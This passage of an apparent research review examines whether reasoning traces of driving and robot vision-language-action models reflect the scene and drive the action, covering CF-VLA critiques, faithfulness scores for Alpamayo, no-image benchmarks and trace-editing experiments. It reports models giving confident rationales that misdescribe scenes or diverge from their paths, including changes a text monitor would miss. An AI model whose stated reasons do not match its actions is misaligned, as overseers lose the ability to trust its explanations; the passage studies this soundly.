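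To create training examples, the researchers first had an earlier version of the model plan a path through each recorded scene twice, once with its own meta-actions and once with meta-actions taken from the human driver's recorded path. They kept the scenes where the model planned a poor path with its own meta-actions but matched the driver's path when given the driver's meta-actions. They left out scenes where the path was just as bad with the driver's meta-actions, because better meta-actions would not help there.

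A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote the critiques from the video, the model's draft and the human driver's meta-actions. It was instructed to explain in at most 80 words why the draft was worse, using specific visual cues, and never to reveal that it knew what the human had done. Each training example consists of the faulty draft, the critique and the human's meta-actions. The training loss excludes the draft, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the mistake.

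The teacher therefore writes its critique in hindsight, like the labellers of the datasets described earlier. It starts with the plan that is supposed to be better and generates a reason for preferring it. In one night-time scene, CF-VLA's draft plan changed lanes after 2.8 seconds. Its critique was that this was premature because the road was clear, and that it could disrupt traffic. The revised plan waited until 4.8 seconds, closer to the human driver's 5.4. The correction was good, but the reasons given for it conflict, since a clear road has little traffic to disrupt.

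#### How much the critique helps

CF-VLA reduces path error by 17.6% compared with a model that outputs only a path, and by about 9% compared with a model that writes meta-actions but never criticises them. Further comparisons help separate the effect of the critique from that of the extra training. The errors below are for the best of several paths proposed without information about the car's route.

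| Version | Path error |
|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 m |
| Meta-actions, then path | 0.841 m |
| The same, with extra training on the selected scenes but no critiques | 0.791 m |
| CF-VLA, prevented from writing critiques | 0.790 m |
| CF-VLA, free to choose | 0.765 m |
| CF-VLA, forced to write a critique every time | 0.932 m |

About two-thirds of CF-VLA's improvement over the meta-action model remains when it can't write critiques, so most of the gain comes from training on hard scenes. When error is averaged over all proposed paths instead of taken from the best one, CF-VLA did slightly better without critiques (1.49 metres compared with 1.56). Forcing the model to write a critique in every scene made its paths worse than having no meta-actions, and it tended to revise good drafts into worse ones. When free to choose, the model wrote a critique in about 15% of scenes, mostly difficult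 ones such as turns and lane changes.

The reduction in collisions also depends on the comparison. The abstract of *Counterfactual VLA* for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, claims better safety without giving a number, while the project page gives 20.5% fewer collisions. That figure matches the comparison with the path-only model, whose paths collided with another road user's recorded path in 2.44% of cases, compared with 1.94% for CF-VLA after two rounds of training. Compared with the meta-action model, CF-VLA had 14.7% fewer collisions after the first round, down from 2.24% to 1.91%. This is the fairer estimate of what the new training added, since both models plan in meta-actions. When the models also received the route, collisions fell from 1.96% to 1.74%, or about 11%.

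#### The consequence nobody checks

A critique such as "Accelerating risks a collision" is a prediction from the video. No simulator runs the draft plan, either when the teacher writes its critique or when CF-VLA writes one on the road. Training only rewards CF-VLA for writing what the teacher would have written.

Checking the counterfactual in the roundabout example would involve comparing when the car reaches the crossing with when the pedestrian clears the lane. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car is 20 metres from the crossing at 8 metres per second and accelerates by 1 metre per second every second. It reaches the crossing after about 2.2 seconds. If the pedestrian has 3 metres of the lane left to cross and walks at 1.5 metres per second, they are clear after 2 seconds and the car narrowly misses them. At 1.2 metres per second they need 2.5 seconds and the car hits them. Braking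 is right at either walking speed, but "I would have hit the pedestrian" is true only at the slower one.

The researchers already had most of what they needed for a rough check on recorded scenes. Their collision score compares a predicted path with the recorded paths of other road users, so it could also have shown whether the path from the original draft would have hit anyone. Such a check would still assume that other people would have moved exactly as they did in the recording, when a pedestrian might well step back from an accelerating car.

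Peng and colleagues report two failures in which a wrong critique made a reasonable plan worse. In the first, the draft plan kept the car in its lane, as the human driver did. According to the critique, the left lane looked less congested, and the revised path drifted into it. In the second, the car was waiting behind a vehicle that had cut in, and the draft plan was to move off after 3.1 seconds. According to the critique, accelerating would ignore a red light and could cause a collision, so the revised plan was to wait for the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver moved off after 4.5 seconds, once the vehicle ahead had left. The draft may have been slightly too early, but the critique left out the main reason to wait, which was the vehicle ahead.

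The car's path doesn't always follow the revised meta-actions either. In a scene with a curve, the critique recommended a left lane change for safety, and the revised meta-actions included one. The human driver stayed in lane, and the car's path remained very close to the human's. Peng and colleagues present this as a success, but the car apparently did not make the recommended lane change.

Longer chains of consequences are probably harder still. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested VLMs on counterfactual questions about videos. The models were reasonably accurate on simple questions but much less accurate when the answer depended on several causal steps. Traffic often involves such steps, as when one car's braking makes a second swerve into the path of a third.

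### Models that disagree with their own counterfactuals

Claims about a changed situation are easier to test, because the model that made the claim can be run on that situation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tests seven language models this way on six sets of text questions. A model answers a question, then rewrites the question so that its own answer would change to a given target. It then answers the rewritten question, and the counterfactual is valid if this answer matches the target.

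In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first amount of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

On these maths problems, between 0% and 13% of the counterfactuals were valid, depending on the model. These rates partly reflect skill at arithmetic, and current models are far better at arithmetic than the 2025 models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Decisions about people are more like a robot's decisions. On hypothetical cases such as whether to grant a loan, five of the seven models produced valid counterfactuals 84% to 90% of the time, and the other two did so 33% and 37% of the time. On predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the rates ranged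 from 0% to 100%. Even valid counterfactuals may not be very informative. For film reviews, most models usually produced valid ones but often rewrote about half of the text or more, which reveals little about which words had mattered.

Validity also changed when the model could still read its earlier answer and the instruction to produce a counterfactual. On the maths problems, it rose from 13% to 61% for the Llama model and from 0% to 86% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The problems were the same, so the models were probably using the target number in the earlier text. In other cases validity fell, as it did for a reasoning model on film reviews, from 92% to 54%.

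These experiments involved no images or robots, but the same procedure would work for the robot in the corridor. If the robot claims it would have driven on had the person been 2 metres away, an experimenter can edit the image or move the person and run the policy again. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' result about earlier text suggests that the experimenter should first clear the claim from the robot's memory. Otherwise the robot may drive on because it has just said it would.

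### Training on actions the robot could have taken

Counterfactuals in words can also serve as training data. In most robot recordings, the scene largely determines what the robot does next. For example, a robot in front of a chest of drawers nearly always opens a drawer, so a policy can learn to do that without using the instruction. Many VLAs ignore a changed instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions that the robot could have followed in the same scene but didn't.

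For example, a robot in a recording drives straight down a hallway. A VLM might suggest "navigate along the left wall" or "drive to the right of the pedestrian". These instructions need matching motions, which the recording doesn't contain. Glossop and colleagues get them as follows:

1. Software divides the recordings into short segments and labels each with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left", "adjust right" or "stop".
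2. A small policy learns to carry out these commands from camera images.
3. At points where the robot could have done something else, the VLM writes an alternative instruction and the simple command that would begin to carry it out.
4. The small policy generates the motion for that command, and the new instruction and motion join the training data.

A policy that only has to be reliable over a short distance therefore computes the motion, while the VLM links the instruction to the command.

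Glossop and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of information. Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction, c the simple command and a the action. The information that the instruction gives about the action, beyond what is in the image, is at least

H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If the robot always goes forward in this hallway, the command is certain from the image alone and both terms are zero. If the training data contains four equally common commands for the same image, and each instruction makes clear which one applies, the first term is 2 bits and the second is still zero. The policy then has to use the instruction to predict the action. This is the same reason that a reasoning trace is more likely to influence a policy if it contains something that the image does not.

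The resulting navigation policy succeeded on 53% of tests with 27 instructions in three indoor and outdoor environments. Glossop and colleagues report a 27% improvement over a VLA trained without the added data. They call their policy CounterfactualVLA, but it is unrelated to Peng and colleagues' model. No robot carried out the added motions before training, so some of them may not fit their instructions. For example, "adjust right" is a reasonable way to start passing a pedestrian on the right, but the motion may be too small to get past them.

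## Whether the rationale matches the scene and the motion

A bystander can see whether a robot's rationale, such as "I stopped because a person is ahead", fits the scene and the motion, but checking hundreds of recorded drives requires rules that software can apply. Those rules must specify which objects a rationale should mention and how slowly a car must be moving to count as stopped, and the results depend heavily on these choices.

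### Scoring the objects and the motion

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, measure grounding by entity fidelity, the overlap between the objects a rationale names and the relevant objects in the scene. With N for the objects named, P for all the objects present and R for the relevant ones among them,

entity fidelity = |N ∩ P| / |N ∪ R|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". An invented object lowers the score, and so does a relevant object that the rationale leaves out.

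Suppose the corridor contains a person, a half-closed door and a bucket, and all three count as relevant. "A person is ahead" names one of the three and scores 1/3. A rationale that names the person, the door and a dog that isn't there scores 2/4, because two of the objects it names are present and the named and relevant objects together number four. The rationale with the imaginary dog therefore scores higher than the true one. If only the person counts as relevant, "a person is ahead" scores 1 and the other rationale scores 2/3.

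Action fidelity is 1 if the path matches the stated action and 0 if it doesn't. A path matches "stop" if it ends at a speed below 0.5 metres per second. It matches "decelerate" if the speed falls by more than 1 metre per second, although the paper gives this threshold in units of acceleration. It matches a turn if it moves more than 1 metre sideways in the stated direction.

Thresholds like these can give the wrong result when a path ends too soon. Alpamayo-R1's paths last 6.4 seconds. A car that starts at 8 metres per second and slows by 1.2 metres per second every second is moving at 0.32 metres per second when its path ends, so it passes the test for "stop". If it slows by only 1.1, it is still moving at 0.96 metres per second and fails, although it would stop less than a second later.

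### Alpamayo-R1 on 100 clips

Mayumu and colleagues applied both scores to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, changing only the random seed. Software searched each trace for keywords from ten object categories and ten action categories. It then compared the objects mentioned with automatic labels of nearby obstacles, which were available for 282 of the 300 runs.

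| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity fidelity | 35.3% |
| Action fidelity | 49.6% |
| Average of the two | 42.5% |
| Hallucinations | 25 of 282 runs (8.9%) |
| Pedestrian nearby but unmentioned | 94 of 282 runs (33.3%) |
| "Stop" in the text but not in the path | 37.9% of stated stops |
| Different explanations when only the seed changed | 88 of 100 clips |

The path matched the direction stated in the trace more often than the stated speed. It always matched when the trace mentioned keeping the lane or nudging to one side, but it matched "decelerate" 69.0% of the time and "stop" 62.1%. In 50 of the 78 mismatches that Mayumu and colleagues counted, the text described the car as slowing or stopping while the path carried on.

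The averages are harder to interpret. A separate consistency score, which compares only the text with the path and ignores the obstacle labels, averaged 48.3%. That is lower than all four rates just given, so some other part of the data must have scored very badly. It may be the traces in which the keywords matched no action, but the paper has no breakdown. If the 78 mismatches are the complete list, at least 222 of the 300 runs had none, which is a much better result than an average of 48.3% would lead readers to expect.

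Runs with an average fidelity of at least 50% also had more accurate paths, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.69 metres compared with 2.28 for the rest. Mayumu and colleagues think this suggests that fidelity can predict danger. It might, but the comparison doesn't adjust for scene difficulty, and a confusing junction could worsen the text and the path separately.

### Pedestrians the text leaves out

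The paper calls the 94 unmentioned pedestrians "missed", but some may have been irrelevant to the driving decision. The software counted a pedestrian as relevant anywhere within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to either side. As written, that rule includes a person 25 metres behind the car or walking away from it on the far pavement. The training traces in *Alpamayo-R1* include only the causes of the decision, so a trace that omits a pedestrian on the pavement may be what NVIDIA wanted. The 94 cases could also come from as few as 32 clips, since each clip was run three times.

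*VLADriveBench* is a cleaner test, because each of its simulated scenes contains a single important object. When a car was stopped in the next lane, blocking nobody, Alpamayo-R1 mentioned it 98.6% of the time from more than 20 metres away but only 56.9% between 10 and 20 metres. Alpamayo 1.5, the later version, fell from 99.3% to 71.7%. Both models always mentioned a car that blocked their own lane. They had evidently detected the harmless car but mentioned it less often as it ceased to matter.

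Not every omitted object was irrelevant, though. Each Alpamayo version failed to mention a pedestrian in the car's own lane, 10 to 20 metres ahead, about a quarter of the time. ORION, a driving VLA that answers questions about the scene before it plans a path, failed about three-quarters of the time. The Alpamayo models would probably do better on real video, because NVIDIA trained them on real roads and the simulator was unfamiliar to them. ORION didn't have this disadvantage, since its training data came from the same simulator.

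In the scenes with a pedestrian in its lane, ORION's texts also contained made-up objects or events more often, in 50% to 72% of cases depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. The Alpamayo models' worst results involved the harmless stopped car, which Alpamayo-R1 sometimes described as overtaking. A check that only looks for the word "car" would miss this hallucination, because the car is real and only its motion is made up.

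### Keyword matching compared with human judgment

Mayumu and colleagues' low hallucination rate may be partly due to their broad definition of a lead vehicle, which included any vehicle ahead that was less than 4 metres to either side. A traffic lane is often about 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the middle of the next lane could qualify. Of the lead vehicles in the model's output, 98.1% matched the labels, but some of those may have been in a neighbouring lane.

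In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. The annotators judged the text without looking at the path, and rejected a trace if it misdescribed the scene, proposed something dangerous or didn't make sense. They rejected 50 traces, 43 of which misdescribed the scene. One trace told the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead "in our lane", but that vehicle was in the adjacent lane. One person labelled most of the traces alone. A second person labelled ten of them and agreed with the first on nine.

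The traces were fairly reliable on routine driving. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 about keeping the lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle. They accepted only 16 of 42 about lane changes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake, where the model has to judge which lane leads where and whether a gap is large enough. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the one-third error rate should not be expected on an ordinary drive.

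They then compared each of the 100 acceptable traces with its path and found that 26 paths did not match their traces. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Yu and colleagues also tried to find the 26 mismatches automatically, using a list of 200 phrases and a set of motion thresholds, much as Mayumu and colleagues had done. This caught nine of them and raised 13 false alarms. A language model that received the path and its position relative to the lane caught 21, with four false alarms. Keyword matching is therefore a poor substitute for human judgment here, and Mayumu and colleagues' percentages are best read as rough estimates.

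Road curvature causes many of the errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Measured from the lane centre, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text stated.

The same problem may explain a contradiction between two studies of the Alpamayo models. Mayumu and colleagues found that every nudge matched its path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared each stated direction with the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo-R1 matched in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The paper doesn't report any correction for the shape of the road, and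 a bend can easily hide a small nudge. Yu and colleagues' 26% is the most trustworthy estimate of the mismatches so far, because people looked at both the video and the path.

Timing can also cause a mismatch. In *VLADriveBench*, the Alpamayo models often braked early for a crossing pedestrian and were barely moving when they got close. They still produced text that said to slow down, while the path held a steady crawl. Alpamayo-R1's text and motion agreed only 40% of the time within 10 metres of the pedestrian. The score counts this as a disagreement, but a passenger who read "slow down" just after the car had slowed would be unlikely to feel misled.

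### Blurred images and changed seeds

Mayumu and colleagues also tested whether the text and the path respond together when the image changes. They blurred the front-camera images, covered a tenth of the picture and ran the model again.

| What changed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text and path | 221 | 83.4% |
| Path only | 38 | 14.3% |
| Text only | 5 | 1.9% |
| Neither | 1 | 0.4% |

They apply the label "faithful" to the 221 runs in which both changed. This is weak evidence, because the text often changes when only the seed does. Across three runs of each clip with clear images and different seeds, the explanations differed in 88 of 100 clips, so two runs of the same clip differed between 59% and 88% of the time on average. With blurred images, the text changed in 85% of runs, and much of that could have happened without any blur.

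The counts also show no sign of a link between the two changes. The text changed in 85.3% of runs and the path in 97.7%. If the changes were unrelated, both would be expected in about 221 runs, which is what Mayumu and colleagues observed. However, the path stayed the same in only six runs, so a link would have been hard to detect. A better test would change something specific and check whether the text changes to match.

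Manalu and colleagues erased 425 objects that three driving models had named in their traces. They removed each object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera image in which it appeared, then ran the model again with the same seed. None of the new traces treated the erased object as present. This is good evidence that the models take the objects in their text from the image, at least when those objects are real. The test could not include invented objects, because there was nothing to erase.

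In the 38 runs where only the path changed, someone monitoring the text would not have known about the change. Mayumu and colleagues call these silent failures. Suppose the blur leads a car to pass a parked van with half a metre less room, while the text remains "nudge left because of the parked van". That text fits both paths, so a reader could not tell from it that the gap had narrowed. Not every such change is a failure, however, because even paths generated from the same blurred images had an average spread of about a metre.

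Their formal definition of faithfulness has a more basic problem. In the notation used earlier, with z for the text, a for the path and o for the scene, it requires

I(z; a | o) ≈ 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the text adds to a prediction of the path once the scene is known. Take a van that a car can pass on either side. One model picks a side at random, writes it down and drives that way. Its text adds 1 bit, so it fails the test. Another model tosses one coin to decide what to write and a second to decide where to drive. Its text and path contradict each other half the time, but they are independent given the scene, so it passes. A model whose text played no part in the driving could pass in the same way. The definition can therefore reward text that has nothing to do with the action.

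### Plausible answers without an image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests VLMs on questions about driving scenes. The models are given clear images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera), and completely black images. The study tested 12 models, two of them built for driving.

When the images were replaced with black ones, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions about what other road users would do and what the car should do. A second language model did the scoring, so the score partly reflects how well GPT-4o writes. Writing well doesn't help on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects move, where guessing would get about 33% right and people got 93.3%.

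| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first three models did about as well without an image as with one, partly because the questions contained clues, such as which camera had recorded an object and where it appeared in the picture. The others did much worse without one, so some models do rely on the image. Two scored below chance, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image.

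Xie and colleagues showed that a sensible-sounding answer about a street is poor evidence that the model used the image, because an answer like "maintain a safe distance" suits almost any street. They didn't show that GPT-4o ignores the road, since a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one.

Many of the models could recognise the damage but rarely mentioned it unprompted. When the question referred to the snow or the broken camera, several began to reply that they couldn't tell, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. A robot built on such a model might explain its actions confidently even when its lens is covered, unless someone asks about the lens.

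Newer models still have this problem. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open models on yes-or-no driving questions and reports confident decisions even without an image. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The best were right about 76% to 78% of the time in bad-weather scenes, but some were heavily biased towards one answer. InternVL3 was right on 85.8% of the questions whose answer was yes and 67.4% of those whose answer was no. A model with that bias will tend to confirm whatever hazard the question mentions. SmolVLM had the opposite bias, scoring 43.8% when the answer was yes and 85.8% when it was no, and would tend to deny hazards that are there.

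Outside driving, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) repeats the no-image test on larger recent models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The models' apparent reliance on images varied with the questions, since removing the images barely affected scores on some tasks and cut them by as much as 60 percentage points on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly without an image.

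### Household agents with impossible instructions

People may also ask a household robot for an object that isn't there. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave language models an instruction and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked for a set of goals that a robot could carry out. They then created mismatches by adding an absent object to the instruction, removing an object that the task needed, or replacing the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. In a fourth variant, they swapped object names for synonyms. The table gives the percentage of objects in the models' goals that were not in the scene, for the more complex of two simulators.

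| Model | Original | Absent object in the instruction | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |

The models should have refused when given an unrelated scene, but they mostly didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Turning off 2.5 Flash's reasoning improved its rate from 36.0% to 18.4%, so more reasoning before answering did not help it detect that the task was impossible.

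Some of the errors counted in these rates may come from translating the instruction rather than misdescribing the scene. The models had to turn an instruction into goals, so a model asked to put the book on the shelf may write "book on shelf" even if the camera recorded no book. This is still an error, because a robot that accepts the goal will look for a book.

Plans that included only objects in the scene could still be wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower. This plan would pass a check for hallucinations because every object in it exists. If a robot explained, "I turned on the shower," it would describe the scene and its action correctly even though the action was wrong.

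### Where the mismatches come from

The best-supported cause of these mismatches is that models rely on expectations learned from text. Chakraborty and colleagues provide the clearest case, because their models received the scene as a list of words and could not have misread an image. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap. Most writing about housework associates laundry with washing machines, and the models followed that association instead of the list. GPT-4o's answers about black images fit the same pattern. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested the effect of these expectations by varying the wording of questions about the same 540 images. All 11 models did worse when the wording contained fewer clues to the answer.

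Training labels may add to the problem by pairing the same objects with the same manoeuvres. If the labels usually explain slowing down by a vehicle ahead, a model can learn to mention one whenever it slows down, even when the vehicle is in the next lane. Alpamayo-R1's traces suggest that it learned some stock sentences. In Mayumu and colleagues' runs, 88 clips produced at least two different explanations each and 12 produced one. If no clips had shared an explanation, there would have been at least 188 different texts. There were only 158, so the model must have used some explanations for more than one clip.

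*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) attributes these errors to reasons written in hindsight rather than taken from whatever determined the motion. This is plausible, but the evidence above is indirect. Confirming it would require training the same model on different labels and comparing the errors. Driving datasets are also unbalanced. In DriveLM, a widely used set of questions about driving, Xie and colleagues found that "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour. They rebalanced the questions for their benchmark, but training on the original set would favour that answer.

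Text and motion may also disagree because many models, including Alpamayo, produce them with separate decoders, so the path need not follow the text. Stated stops fail more often than stated nudges, and the test's thresholds are a simpler explanation for this than a flaw in the decoder. A car can keep its lane without doing anything unusual, but to pass the test for "stop" it has to be almost stationary within 6.4 seconds. Mayumu and colleagues argue instead that Alpamayo's action expert handles sideways movement well but has no explicit way to commit to a speed. That is doubtful, because the expert outputs accelerations and can represent a stop.

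In the most relevant comparison, by Manalu and colleagues, AutoVLA moved in its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another, while the Alpamayo models did so in about half. AutoVLA generates its text and its path as one sequence of tokens, with no separate decoder for the motion. But it also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either depending on the other.

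## Whether the rationale influences the action

AutoVLA's stated decision appears to have little influence on the path it plans. Manalu and colleagues replaced the sentence that states the decision with a decision from a different scene, so that "slow down" might become "accelerate". On average, the path moved only about a centimetre more than it did when they reworded the original sentence without changing its meaning. AutoVLA's path had nearly always matched its stated direction on this dataset, so such agreement does not show that the text influences the path.

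Testing whether the rationale influences the action requires overwriting the text, as in the corridor example, because the model can produce both an accurate sentence and the right motion from the camera image without the sentence affecting the motion.

The test holds the observation o fixed and changes only the text. With z for the policy's own text and z′ for the replacement, the comparison is between

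policy(a | z, o) and policy(a | z′, o)

If the two are the same, the text has no effect on the action, however accurate it is.

Models can rank in opposite orders on how well their rationales agree with their actions and how much the rationales influence those actions. In *VLADriveBench*, ORION's text agreed best with its driving but had no effect on it. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well but had a strong effect, which varied with how visually prominent the relevant object was.

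### Swapping object names in DeepThinkVLA

The best evidence that a reasoning trace can influence a robot arm's actions comes from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, in which Trinh and colleagues edited the traces written by DeepThinkVLA. This policy writes a new trace every ten simulation steps, then generates the next ten actions from the image, the instruction and the trace. The main experiment used ten tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of robot simulations.

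The researchers used software to replace every occurrence of each object name with another name from a fixed list. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this swap in the instruction, the trace or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition (60 per task). An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
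|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects, because the policy wrote it from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

For the last row, software ran the policy twice at every step. The first run used the correct instruction, and the software kept the trace but discarded the actions. The second run used that trace with the wrong instruction, and its actions moved the arm. The correct instruction could therefore affect the arm's movements only through the trace.

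The last two rows have the same starting positions and the same wrong instructions, so the trace accounts for the difference of 47.8 percentage points. The image could not have supplied the missing information, because all ten tasks take place in the same scene. Success rose on every task. If the trace made no difference and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise on all ten about once in 1,024 experiments.

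However, the influence was only partial. Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The influence also varied greatly between tasks. With the wrong instruction, a correct trace raised success from 3.3% to 90% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10% at putting a wine bottle on a rack.

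Some of the remaining gap is probably due to the arm following the wrong instruction. Two contradictory texts might also have disrupted the policy more than either would alone, and the duplicated pair of markers left around an inserted trace may also have contributed. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also can't separate the benefit of supplying a correct trace from the benefit of removing a wrong one. That would require another condition with an empty trace.

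The 20.8-point loss from a wrong trace alone may understate the trace's influence, since most names on the list belonged to objects that were not in the scene. Trinh and colleagues replayed five episodes in which the robot had to turn on the stove. When the trace named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk), the robot still turned on the stove. In the two episodes where the trace named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, the robot went for it. One of those traces ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Five episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the average combines wrong traces that did no harm with wrong traces the robot could act on.

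*When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that, in experiments by Trinh and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to object names in its reasoning trace but not to sentence order, spatial terms or garbled words. This helps explain why other edits to the same policy's traces failed to move the gripper in the intended direction. A person reading the trace can learn something about which object the robot will go for, but should trust spatial terms such as "to the left" much less.

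Other policies may depend on their traces far more. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of the robot policy GraspVLA in which the trace and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

### When the image already fixes the task

A wrong trace did much less damage in LIBERO's three other task groups, which have ten tasks each. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* attributes this to how much the scene reveals about the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) independently support this explanation in *When Vision Overrides Language*, where they ran other policies on the same groups without any instruction.

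| Task group | What the policy needs from language | Loss from a wrong trace, DeepThinkVLA | Success with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT | Success with no instruction, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten tasks to do | 19.3 points | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Long | Very little | 4.7 points | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Object | Which object goes in the basket | 3.2 points | 98.2% | 56.6% |

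(The 19.3 points come from an earlier run of the main experiment's tasks, on a slightly different software setup.)

Each of the ten scenes in the "Object" group has only one task, so a policy can learn which object to pick up in each scene without relying on language. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, evidently did this. If a policy can work out the task from the image, a wrong trace has little effect on its action.

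This also limits what an experimenter can conclude when overwriting a trace doesn't change the robot's behavior. The policy may never use the trace's text, or it may not have needed the text in that scene. The test is more informative in a scene that allows several actions.

In a familiar scene, a policy can perform the task it learned there instead of the one it is instructed to do. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes. Each new task is possible in its scene, but the policies had been trained on few or no demonstrations of it there. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

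Lack of skill explains only part of this. On the 15 tasks that involved objects previously in the background, average success across three policies doubled from 20% to 40% when Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the familiar task. The arms could carry out more of the new tasks than they had attempted, but they reverted to the familiar task when its object was in view.

LIBERO-CF changes the instruction rather than a reasoning trace, so it doesn't show how a policy's own text would affect its actions. It does show that the image can override even a direct instruction. A policy with this weakness could write a sound plan for the new task and then carry out the old one.

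### Edited reasoning in driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models by editing the models' text. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, had a language model rewrite the decision, or substituted a decision from another scene. Because any edit might disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. They also blanked the cameras to see how far each model's path moved without images. The table gives the average change in the path in metres.

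| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Both models normally receive text at this point, so removing it may have an effect simply because the resulting input is unusual.

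Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. Deleting its text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but rewriting the decision moved the path by 64 centimetres. A test that only deleted the text would have suggested that it had no influence. The model can evidently plan without the text but still responds to its meaning when present. The largest of these effects was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is substantial given how drastic blanking is.

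These figures measure how far the path moved, but not whether the change matched the new text. If someone changed "nudge right" to "nudge left" and the car swerved farther right, it would still score as highly responsive.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a different result for Alpamayo 1.5. They inserted five conflicting rationales into a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, including one calling for emergency braking at a red light and one for a left turn. The model's path barely changed. OpenREAD, another driving model, also produced nearly the same path each time. It began to respond to the text only when the researchers hid the camera images. Removing the text left Alpamayo 1.5's path almost unchanged, which agrees with Manalu and colleagues' deletion test.

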